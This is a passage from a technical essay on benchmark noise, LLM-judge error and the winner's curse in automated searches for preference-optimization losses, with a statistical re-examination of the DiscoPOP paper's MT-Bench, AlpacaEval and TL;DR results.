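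Even 85% agreement is too low to detect a lead of 0.05 reliably. Suppose candidate B gives the better answer in 84 of the 160 turns and candidate A in the other 76, always by one point. B then leads by 8 points, or 0.05 on average. If the judge prefers the worse answer in a random 15% of the turns, B's expected lead shrinks to 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. B would tie with A or fall behind about 30% of the time.

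Systematic errors are worse. The judge in this example makes about 24 errors. If A's answers are longer and the judge scores longer answers higher, 15 of the errors might favor A and 9 might favor B. A would then lead by 4 points, and regrading would give the same result.

A judge may also give one answer a lower grade than another and still prefer it in a direct comparison, as *TrustJudge* (2025) found. In Yagubyan's experiment, judges often clearly preferred one of two answers whose average grades barely differed. Agreement on which answer is better is therefore weak evidence that a judge can measure a small difference in average grades.

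### When the judge changes during the search

A hundred half-hour training runs take 50 hours if run one after another, so the judge may grade the first and last candidates days apart. If the judge's scores for work of the same quality rose by 0.1 points after the first day, every later candidate would have an advantage larger than many of the differences between losses. The higher scores would also falsely indicate progress to GPT-4 when it proposes the next loss.

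Scores can change a lot when a different model does the grading. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), the same MT-Bench answers averaged 3.36 with GPT-4 as the judge and 2.48 with GPT-4 Turbo. According to the paper, a provider can change a hosted model without telling its users. Sunkavalli found that all five version changes in the essay experiment shifted the scores by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000.

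These changes were between models with different names, so a careful developer would notice them. There is less evidence of silent changes within a few days. Zhu and Zhang found almost the same agreement between repeats on different days (0.800) as on the same day (0.805), so time added little noise.

A developer can check for drift by regrading a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. In a loss search, the fixed set could be DPO's 160 saved answers. At the assumed spread of 0.7 points, grading each answer once each time would reliably detect a shift of 0.22 points, and grading it four times would detect a shift of 0.11. Smaller shifts could go unnoticed, so it is safer to save every candidate's answers and regrade the leading ones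 together with DPO's in a single session. That makes the final comparison fair, but it can't undo any influence drift had on GPT-4's proposals.

Editing the grading prompt halfway through would cause the same problem. Yagubyan gave the judges two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from only 20 verdicts, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Keeping the prompt the same avoids favoring early or late candidates, but another equally sensible wording might have produced a different winner.

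### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, even though both came from the same company. In the *CyclicJudge* experiment, three different models came first depending on which of the five judges did the grading. Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself 8.02 points, enough to tie for first place, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99.

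A panel need not cost more calls. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each answer gets one verdict but every judge grades an equal share. They compared this with other ways of spending five calls per question, and counted how often the top model differed from the one favored by the full panel:

| Method | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
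| All five judges on one answer per question | 27% |
| Rotating judges | 20% |

The standard in this test was the average of the same five judges, so the percentages measure agreement with the panel, not whether the panel is right. A loss search should also have the same judge grade every candidate's answer to a given question. Otherwise, differences in strictness between judges would add noise to the paired comparison.

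No panel can average away an error that all its members share. If each judge's error in comparing two candidates has a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the error of a panel of K judges has a standard deviation of

s√(r + (1 − r)/K).

If one judge's error has a standard deviation of s = 0.1 points and the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error to 0.077 points, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.071. Errors may be less correlated between judges from different companies, but if all the judges score long answers too high, their average will too.

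Human grades can reveal a shared error. Sunkavalli used human scores for 100 essays to correct each judge's average strictness, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. In a loss search with a single judge, this correction would shift every candidate's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

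## How far the best of many scores overstates the truth

In the dice example, no single average was biased, but the highest one was too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that the same thing happens whenever someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The term seems to come from their paper, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

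The best score tends to be too high even when every candidate's score is unbiased. A candidate's errors average zero over all repetitions of the training and the benchmark, but a search reports its score as the best only when it wins, and it wins more often when its error is positive. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The option with the higher estimate is chosen. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four. The chosen estimate is too low only when both are, so on average it is too high by half the fixed amount.

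Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof of the general result in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let W be the candidate with the highest measured score and B the one with the highest true score.

1. W's error is its measured score minus its true score. B's true score is at least as high as W's, so W's error is at least W's measured score minus B's true score.
2. W's measured score is at least as high as B's, so that difference is at least B's measured score minus B's true score, which is B's own error.
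3. B is the same candidate however the noise falls, so its error averages zero. W's average error therefore can't be negative.

If noise sometimes makes a worse candidate win, W's average error is above zero. The proof holds for any number of candidates and any pattern of noise, but it doesn't give the size of the error.

### A hundred equally good losses

Let e be the standard deviation of a candidate's measured score around its true score, which is the square root of V in the variance formula. Suppose K candidates have the same true score, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The winner's measured score is then the highest of K random draws from the same bell curve.

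If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw is less than x standard deviations above the mean, the chance that all K draws are is Φ(x) multiplied by itself K times. For x = 2, Φ is 0.977. Ten draws all stay below 2 with a probability of 79%, but a hundred do so with a probability of only 10%. The average of the highest draw, in standard deviations, is the expected maximum, κ (kappa). For equally good candidates,

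selection inflation = e × κ.

With e = 0.1 points on MT-Bench, this gives:

| Candidates | Expected maximum κ | Selection inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.154 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.324 |

The best of 100 identical losses therefore looks 0.25 points better on average than it is. The error is consistent and would be between 0.19 and 0.33 points in 90% of such searches.

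The expected maximum has no simple exact formula. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) recommends (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 2.50 for 100 candidates. The better-known shortcut √(2 ln K) is much less accurate, giving 3.03 for 100 candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that for four candidates the shortcut gives 1.67, when the true value is 1.03.

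The inflation is proportional to the standard error e, so a developer who knows e can rescale the table. With the earlier illustrative values for the variance formula, one training run scored on 80 questions had a standard error of 0.138, so the best of 100 identical losses would look 0.35 points too good.

### When the losses really differ

Now suppose that the true scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. A candidate's measured score differs from the group average for two reasons, its real quality and its error. These are independent, so their variances add up, and the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The reliability is the share of that variance that comes from real differences:

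h² = s² / (s² + e²).

Reliability also determines how much of a candidate's lead is real. Among all the candidates that measure 0.3 points above average, some are really that good, while others are less good and were lucky. For bell curves, their true scores are on average h² × 0.3 above the group average. The search picks the winner only by its measured score, so the same proportion applies to the winner. This leads to the inflation in three steps:

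1. The winner's measured score is on average √(s² + e²) × κ above the group average, because it is the highest of K draws from the wider bell curve.
2. Its true score is on average h² × √(s² + e²) × κ above the group average.
3. The selection inflation is the difference, (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ.

Hu and Tang derive the same formula and point out that step 2 is the breeder's equation from genetics. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yield, the cows' daughters produce more milk than average but less than their mothers, because part of the mothers' advantage was not hereditary.

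For s = e = 0.1 and 100 candidates, the reliability is 0.5 and the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.141. The winner measures 0.355 points above average. Half of that lead, 0.177, is real, and the other half is inflation. The table below keeps e at 0.1 and changes only the real differences:

| Standard deviation of true scores (s) | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Inflation |
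|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.251 | 0 | 0.251 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.056 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.561 | 0.449 | 0.112 |

The inflation is largest when the candidates are identical, whether or not the distributions are bell curves. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, and it always equals the largest when the candidates are identical. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove a related result for models tested on the same questions: the expected top score exceeds the best model's true score by the most when all the models are equally good. A developer who knows e but not s can therefore use e × κ as an upper limit.

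Calculating the inflation requires repeated measurements of the same loss to estimate e, because a list of measured scores shows only the total spread. Suppose 100 measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.141. The winner's score is inflated by 0.06 points if e is 0.06, but by 0.30 points if e is 0.13.

More questions reduce the inflation, but slowly. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for models of equal ability, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. This calculation treats each model as fixed, which suits a leaderboard but leaves out the variation between training runs that affects a loss search. With the illustrative values and one training run per loss, going from 80 questions to 1,800 would reduce the inflation for 100 identical losses only from 0.35 to 0.26.

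### Why more candidates still help

The inflation grows with the number of candidates, so it may seem safer to test fewer. But the winner's expected true score grows too. With s = e = 0.1:

| Candidates | Measured lead | True lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 1,000 | 0.458 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

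Testing 100 candidates instead of 10 yields a loss function that is on average 0.07 points better, though its score is also inflated by 0.07 points more. The winner's curse is therefore a reason to distrust the winning score, but not to stop searching. The true lead and the inflation grow equally fast here only because the reliability is 0.5. At a reliability of 0.2, the true lead still grows, but the inflation grows four times as fast.

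This assumes that the developer measures every candidate as precisely as before and that the extra candidates are as good on average as the first ones. The first 10 candidates bring a true lead of 0.109, but the next 90 add only 0.068. If s is zero, extra candidates increase the inflation without adding to the true lead.

### How often the winner is the best loss

For a candidate to be the right choice, it must have both the highest measured score and the highest true score. The probability that this happens is

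P = K ∫∫ f(t, x) F(t, x)^(K−1) dt dx,

where f is the probability density of one candidate having true score t and measured score x, and F is the chance that another candidate is below it on both. Solving this numerically for s = e = 0.1 gives about 43% for 10 candidates and 23% for 100. The second figure is much better than the 1% chance of a random pick, but the search still misses the best loss more than three times out of four.

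The reliability would have to be much higher for the search to pick the truly best candidate half the time. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations of how strongly two sets of scores must correlate for the same candidate to come first in both half the time. The required correlation is 0.783 for 10 candidates, 0.890 for 50 and 0.910 for 100. The correlation between measured and true scores is the square root of the reliability, so 100 candidates require a reliability of 0.83. If e is 0.1, the true scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.22 points.

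*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also argues that the probability of finding the very best candidate is a poor measure of a selection method. This probability falls towards that of a random pick as the number of candidates grows, even though the winner keeps getting better. In the example with 100 losses, the truly best loss is on average 0.25 points above the group average and the winner is 0.18 above it. The winner therefore falls short of the best by about 0.07 points on average, much less than the 0.177 points by which its score overstates its true performance.

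The winner's true rank can still be surprisingly low. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, derived the theory for two correlated measurements. With 100 losses and a reliability of 0.5, on average roughly seven of the other 99 are truly better than the winner. If a rejected candidate beats the winner in a later comparison, that doesn't mean anyone made a mistake in the search.

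With fewer candidates and clear gaps between them, the right choice is much more likely. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with a gap of Δ between neighbors. The first version of their table understated the inflation because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these values, with both the gap and the inflation in units of e:

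| Gap between neighbors | Inflation in the 2006 paper | Corrected inflation | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A search can overstate its result even when it usually picks the best loss. If three losses were 0.1 points apart and e was also 0.1, the search would pick the best one 73% of the time, but the winner's score would still be 0.054 points too high.

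Top scores on public leaderboards also overstate the truth. When SWE-bench Verified listed 173 entries, two were tied for first place with 79.2% of the tasks solved. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

They also ranked the models again on random sets of tasks drawn from the benchmark. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model in 26.4%. These figures probably make the ranking look less stable than it is, since each draw had only about 270 tasks instead of the full 500. But the three models came first almost equally often, which is a good reason not to treat one of them as the best.

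### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the errors are independent and equally large, and that the true scores follow a bell curve. None of these assumptions is exactly true of a loss search.

**Shared errors.** An easy set of questions raises every score but leaves the winner's lead unchanged, so e in the formula should include only the errors that differ between candidates. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation r, the part that differs has standard deviation e√(1 − r). With e = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the best of 100 identical losses looks 0.177 points better than average, instead of 0.251. In Smith and Winkler's example with two options, the average overestimate disappears if both errors are always the same.

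It is easy to include the shared errors by mistake when taking e from published error bars. In the earlier MT-Bench example, setting e to the unpaired standard error of 0.22 would give an inflation of 0.56 for 100 identical losses. Dividing the paired standard error of 0.13 by √2 instead gives an e of 0.095 for each candidate and an inflation of 0.24, not counting luck in training.

A language model that proposes losses often proposes near-duplicates of its earlier ideas. Suppose that 100 candidates are really ten different losses, each proposed ten times with trivial changes, and that s = e = 0.1. If the ten versions of each loss also have identical errors, the search effectively has ten candidates, and the inflation is 0.109. The errors could be identical if every run used the same data order and the models answered without random sampling.

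If each version has its own errors, there are still 100 chances of a lucky score but only ten of finding a good loss. The winner then scores about 0.33 points above average but is only about 0.13 points better, so its score is inflated by 0.20. With 100 truly different losses, the true lead and the inflation were both 0.177. Near-duplicates with independent errors therefore give a worse winner with a more inflated score. But they also make e easy to estimate, because differences between their scores must be almost entirely noise.

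**Broken losses.** Some candidates may ruin the model during training. They never win, but they greatly increase the spread of the scores, which makes the benchmark look more reliable than it is among the working ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 losses work and have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the other ten score 2 points lower. With e = 0.1, the reliability across all 100 is 0.97, and the formula gives an inflation of 0.04. But the winner comes from the 90 working losses, where the reliability is only 0.2, so the real inflation is about 0.22.

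Hu and Tang observed this effect when language models rewrote their own instructions. A few rewrites were disastrous, and in such cases the bell-curve formula overstated reliability. A developer can avoid most of the error by leaving out obviously broken losses before calculating reliability. There should be a wide gap between their scores and the rest, because a cutoff among closely spaced scores would also remove good losses that scored poorly by chance.

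A long tail on the other side has the opposite effect, because an outstanding loss can win with little luck. A winner whose lead over the second-best candidate is many times larger than e therefore deserves more trust than the formula implies.

**Unequal noise.** Some losses may train less steadily than others, as KTO seemed to do in Li's repeated runs. Picking the highest score favors these losses. Suppose 100 losses are equally good on average, but 50 have an e of 0.05 and 50 have an e of 0.15. One of the unsteady losses will almost always win, and its score will be about 0.34 points too high. Using the group's average e of 0.112 for every loss would give an estimate of only 0.28. Developers who want dependable results would also prefer a steady loss to an unsteady one with the same average.

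### One noisy run of the control

So far we have compared the winner with the average candidate. In practice, researchers report its gain over DPO, and DPO's measured score also has an error. If DPO's single run scores 0.1 points too low, all 100 candidates' gains look 0.1 points larger than they are.

Suppose the average candidate is exactly as good as DPO and s = e = 0.1. About 50 of the 100 candidates should score higher than DPO. If DPO's score is 0.1 points too low, about 76 will. Researchers might conclude that the language model is good at inventing losses, when the extra 26 are due to one unlucky DPO run. DPO's score will be at least 0.1 points too low in about one search in six. It is equally likely to be at least 0.1 points too high, in which case about 24 candidates or fewer would beat it.

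The control's error averages zero over many searches, so it does not change the expected inflation of 0.177. But each search has only one control score, and its error raises the standard deviation of the overstatement from about 0.08 to 0.13 points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, errors specific to each candidate made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain. The rest was common to all the candidates, which were compared with the same control on the same questions.

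Repeating the control run can reduce this error, but adding candidates can't. With the illustrative values from the variance formula, training DPO four times instead of once would reduce the standard error of its score from 0.138 to 0.078, and would add only three training runs to a search with 100 candidates.

The claimed gain also depends on how good the average candidate is. Suppose the candidates are on average 0.2 points worse than DPO, because most changes to a well-tested loss do harm. With s = e = 0.1, the best of 100 has a measured score 0.355 points above the candidates' average, so it appears to beat DPO by 0.155 points. Its true score is 0.177 points above that average, which makes it 0.023 points worse than DPO.

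## What DiscoPOP's published scores can and cannot show

Lu and colleagues published MT-Bench scores for the seven losses they kept, three losses designed by people, and a second DPO model, the official one from Hugging Face. The search reused that model's training recipe.

| Loss | Form | MT-Bench score | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, blended by how much ρ varies | 7.978 | 0.090 |
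| AQL | Logistic and hinge, blended by ρ | 7.953 | 0.065 |
| PADLL | Logistic, with half weight for wrongly ranked pairs | 7.941 | 0.053 |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, blended by the distance of ρ from a moving value | 7.931 | 0.043 |
| CELL | Logistic and exponential in equal parts | 7.925 | 0.037 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | Logistic for negative ρ, exponential for positive ρ | 7.916 | 0.028 |
| PFL | Logistic or hinge, depending on which answer is more probable | 7.900 | 0.012 |
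| DPO | Logistic | 7.888 | 0 |
| SLiC | Hinge | 7.881 | −0.007 |
| DPO, official model | Logistic | 7.810 | −0.078 |
| KTO | Based on how people value gains and losses | 7.603 | −0.285 |

LRML, the loss later named DiscoPOP, leads DPO by a total of about 4.5 points across 160 judge scores. Lowering five of LRML's scores by one point each would erase that lead. DBAQL, the top scorer, leads DPO by only about 14.5 points in total.

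The table has no error bars, so it doesn't show whether leads of this size could be due to noise. But the paper's appendix contains enough information for a rough estimate of the noise.

### Near-repeats of DPO in the run log

The paper has no deliberate repeats of a loss, but the appendix prints a run of the search, and the first loss that GPT-4 proposed in it is almost identical to DPO. This "logistic margin loss" subtracts 0.1 from ρ and then applies the DPO formula. Since β is 0.05, βρ changes by only 0.005:

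f(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−(βρ − 0.005))).

A pair's effect on training depends on the slope of f. If βρ = x, the slope has a size of 1/(1 + e^x) for DPO and 1/(1 + e^(x − 0.005)) for the margin loss. The second divided by the first is

(1 + e^x) / (1 + e^(x − 0.005)).

This ratio is close to 1 for very negative x, 1.0025 at x = 0, and never more than e^0.005, or about 1.005. The margin loss's gradient on a pair is therefore at most about 0.5% larger than DPO's.

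Yet the model trained with it scored 7.709, which is 0.178 points below DPO and a gap more than six times as large as LRML's lead over DPO. The gap is most likely noise, because a 0.5% change in the slopes can hardly make a loss that much worse. But the change can slightly alter the first update, after which the two training runs diverge, and each finished model's answers are then sampled randomly.

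GPT-4 wrote that the margin loss had outperformed the hinge loss and IPO, although both had scored higher (7.881 and 7.84). After two later losses with margins also scored poorly, it attributed the low scores to the margins and tried other ideas.

The official DPO model is another near-repeat, because it comes from the same recipe. However, its score of 7.810 is the only one in the table that can't be an average of 160 verdicts in whole or half points. It may be a figure already rounded to two decimals, perhaps from a separate evaluation, or some verdicts may be missing. If a different version of the judge graded this model, its score is less useful as a repeat.

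The three scores (7.888, 7.810 and 7.709) have a mean of 7.802 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. With only two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.05 to 0.56, if the errors are normally distributed.

A fourth score, 7.872, narrows the interval somewhat. It comes from the model trained with the loss that weighted pairs by their position in the batch. That loss is also almost the same as DPO, because each GPU processed two pairs at a time and gave them nearly equal weights, 0.47 and 0.53, and the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any constant factor in the loss. With all four scores, the standard deviation is 0.08 and the interval is 0.05 to 0.30.

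The log contains another pair of similar losses. PADLL scored 7.941, and GPT-4 then proposed a variant that subtracts a margin of 0.2 from ρ, which scored 7.613. The slopes of the two losses differ by at most about 1%, except for preference pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2, which get half as much weight in the variant. If the two losses are equally good, the gap of 0.328 points implies a noise level of 0.23, far more than the DPO repeats suggest.

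The score gap between PADLL and its variant probably overstates the typical noise because of the winner's curse. PADLL has the highest score in the log, and GPT-4 wrote the variant because PADLL had scored so well. The comparison between DPO and the margin loss has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4 started from DPO because it had the highest score of the four losses in the prompt.

### How much of the top score could be luck

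The log contains 14 scored candidates. One of them, a loss with label smoothing, scored only 6.425 and clearly failed. The other 13 have a mean of 7.70 and a standard deviation of 0.178. Comparing this spread with the noise gives the reliability, and the formula for selection inflation then gives the expected overstatement for the best of 100 candidates:

| Scores used to estimate the noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Reliability | Expected inflation |
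|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, margin loss, official model | 0.089 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| These three and the position-weighted loss | 0.081 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| DPO and margin loss only | 0.126 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| The first three, plus PADLL and its variant as a separate pair | 0.153 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

DBAQL's lead over DPO is 0.09, so the expected inflation is at least as large as the lead in every row.

This comparison is a little unfair to DBAQL because DPO's score, the highest of the four near-repeats, was probably lucky too. DBAQL leads the average of the first three, 7.802, by 0.18 points. Subtracting the inflation leaves a true lead of about 0.06 with the first row's estimate and a deficit of about 0.15 with the last row's. The published scores are consistent with DBAQL being either worse than DPO or slightly better.

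These estimates assume that the near-repeats have the same true score, that their errors are typical of all the candidates, and that the 13 candidates in the log are representative of the roughly 100 that Lu and colleagues tested. The estimates also depend heavily on the lowest of the 13 scores, 7.331, which comes from a loss that leaves the reference model out of its logistic term. Without that score, the reliability in the first row falls from 0.75 to 0.62 and the inflation rises to 0.14.

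The formula also assumes normal distributions, which don't fit very well here. With a mean of 7.70 and a standard deviation of 0.178, the best of 100 candidates should score about 8.14, but the actual best was 7.978. Perhaps the scores in the log are more spread out than those in the rest of the search, or a new loss can easily be much worse than DPO but not much better. The inflation could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

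A simpler comparison avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose GPT-4 had proposed DPO itself 100 times, with a true score of 7.80 and a noise level of 0.089. The expected top score would be about 8.03, higher than anything the search found. With only 25 repeats, it would still be about 7.98. But if the noise were only 0.05, the expected top score from 100 repeats would be about 7.93, and luck would be a less convincing explanation for the scores of DBAQL and AQL.

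DBAQL may be close to a repeat of DPO. Its code blends the logistic and exponential losses, and the logistic share depends on the variance of ρ within the batch. If the two pairs on a GPU have ρ values of 12 and 4, the variance is 32 and the logistic share is practically 100%, which leaves DPO with a β of 0.056 instead of 0.05. DBAQL differs substantially from DPO only while the values of ρ are close together, as they are at the start of training. The code also calculates the "adaptive quantile" in the loss's name but never uses it.

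### The held-out tests

In addition to using MT-Bench, Lu and colleagues tested all seven losses on three tasks that the search had not used. They reported standard errors for two of those tasks.

The first was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answer to each prompt with GPT-4's answer. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) defines the win rate as the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. That paper reports 805 prompts, while Lu and colleagues report 841. Both counts are about ten times the number of questions in MT-Bench.

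For the second task, Lu and colleagues trained new models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 8,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. A judge compared 694 of each model's summaries with summaries that people had preferred.

| Loss | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | TL;DR win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| AQL | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
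| PADLL | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| AQFL | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| CELL | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |
| DPO | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, official model | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | not tested |

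DBAQL, the winner on MT-Bench, scored below DPO in all three columns. More generally, the order of the seven losses on MT-Bench is a poor predictor of their order elsewhere. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) is about 0.32 with the AlpacaEval win rate, 0.14 with the length-controlled version and 0.00 with TL;DR.

A rank correlation of 0.32 from only seven losses has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.9, so MT-Bench could still be a good guide. All seven losses also come from the top of the MT-Bench ranking, and their scores are within 0.078 points of each other. That range is smaller than the estimated noise in a single score, so their order would be largely random even if MT-Bench could separate good losses from bad ones among the full hundred.

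The results on the two held-out tasks agree better with each other. The rank correlation between the AlpacaEval and TL;DR win rates is 0.68, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. PADLL and LRML did well on both tasks, while PFL came last on both. PADLL and PFL were 0.04 points apart on MT-Bench, but the gap between them on AlpacaEval was more than four standard errors.

LRML's advantage over DPO is much less certain. On AlpacaEval, LRML won 13.21% of comparisons and DPO won 11.23%, a difference of 1.98 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.02² + 0.97²), or 1.41, so LRML is ahead by 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but the published averages don't allow one.

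PADLL's lead is larger, at 2.0 standard errors, but it is the largest of seven. If all seven losses were as good as DPO and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be that far ahead about 15% of the time.

These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, which the two DPO models suggest is important. The official DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 14.73% and the other had 12.81%, a gap almost as large as LRML's lead over the weaker one. LRML's win rate was 14.78%, only 0.05 percentage points above the official DPO model's.

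Lu and colleagues also compared each model with the fine-tuned model that all the training runs started from. LRML had the highest length-controlled win rate, 65.18% compared with 63.34% for DPO, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. They called the difference between the top losses significant only for this result. But Hugging Face's official DPO model scored 59.88%, so two models trained with the same loss differed by 3.46 points, nearly twice LRML's lead. Hugging Face may have trained its model under slightly different conditions, so seed noise may not explain the whole gap. The gap still shows that the reported standard errors are too small for comparing losses.

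AlpacaEval also can't correct for a lucky training run in the search. Lu and colleagues seem to have tested the same chat models on both benchmarks, so a model that happened to turn out well would do better on both. The summarization task is more independent because it required new training. There, DPO scored 0.64 points higher than LRML, a difference of 0.4 standard errors.

The length-controlled TL;DR results, which the table leaves out, are harder to trust. Lu and colleagues report the standard errors as 0.00 and note that the values were too small to print, which is hard to believe for 694 summaries. KTO and AQL both got exactly 50.0% against the starting model after the length correction, although their uncorrected win rates were 51.15% and 46.00%.

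In the third task, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and much older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier instead of a judge. They repeated the training with nine values of β and plotted the classifier's score against how far each model had moved from the reference model. With β between 0.025 and 0.1, LRML got higher scores than DPO while staying closer to the reference. But it failed to train properly when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the search had only used a β of 0.05.

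### Choosing LRML after the held-out tests

Lu and colleagues singled out LRML after seeing how all seven losses performed on the held-out tasks, and partly because of its unconventional properties. Because the held-out scores influenced that choice, they are a fair test of the seven losses as a group but not of LRML.

The inflation from this second selection is probably modest. The seven AlpacaEval win rates have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, about twice their standard errors, so a good part of the differences is real. The formula gives an inflation of about 0.6 points for the best of seven, counting only the reported standard errors. LRML's score is probably inflated by less than that, because LRML came third and was chosen partly for its shape, which adds no inflation unless the shape affects the random error in the score. But LRML led DPO by only 2 points, and the inflation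 would be larger if the calculation included random variation in training.

The paper's abstract makes DiscoPOP (LRML) sound like a clearer winner than it was. It calls DiscoPOP the best performing of the discovered losses, although PADLL scored higher on MT-Bench and had higher win rates on AlpacaEval and TL;DR.

Lu and colleagues are more careful in the main text. They report results for all seven losses, including those that did worse than DPO, and say that most of the differences among the top losses on AlpacaEval are not significant. They also included a second DPO model and printed the run log, without which nobody could estimate the noise from the paper.

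Unusually, the LRML loss rises with ρ between about −2.4 and 1.4, so at the start of training it pushes the model towards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that pairs with unreliable labels fall in this region. In the film review data, 1.35% of the training pairs ended up there, and the two reviews in these pairs were much closer in sentiment than usual.

PADLL and LRML may both have done well because, compared with DPO, they shift training toward pairs that the model ranks correctly. PADLL halves the weight of wrongly ranked pairs. Outside its unusual region, LRML leaves the weight of those pairs unchanged and gives correctly ranked pairs up to twice as much weight. CELL and PFL shift training the other way, and they had the two lowest win rates on AlpacaEval. But the hinge loss also favors correctly ranked pairs compared with DPO, and it won only 10.67% of comparisons. The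 pattern may be a coincidence, since it is easy to find an explanation for seven results after seeing them.

### How much preference losses really differ

High scores on noisy benchmarks would be easier to believe if preference losses usually differed a lot in performance. These differences are hard to measure fairly because each loss may need its own settings. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's performance depends strongly on β and the learning rate, and that developers need to tune both for each model, dataset and benchmark.

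The DiscoPOP search used DPO's settings throughout, which may have held back losses better suited to other settings. But GPT-4 could change β indirectly by rescaling ρ inside a loss, so the candidates got some tuning that DPO did not. One candidate in the log is DPO with half the usual β, and DBAQL is mostly DPO with a slightly higher β.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight losses the same chance. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss, then compared the best results. The largest difference was between two families of losses. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, depend only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Pointwise losses push the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B:

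| Loss | Family | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 |

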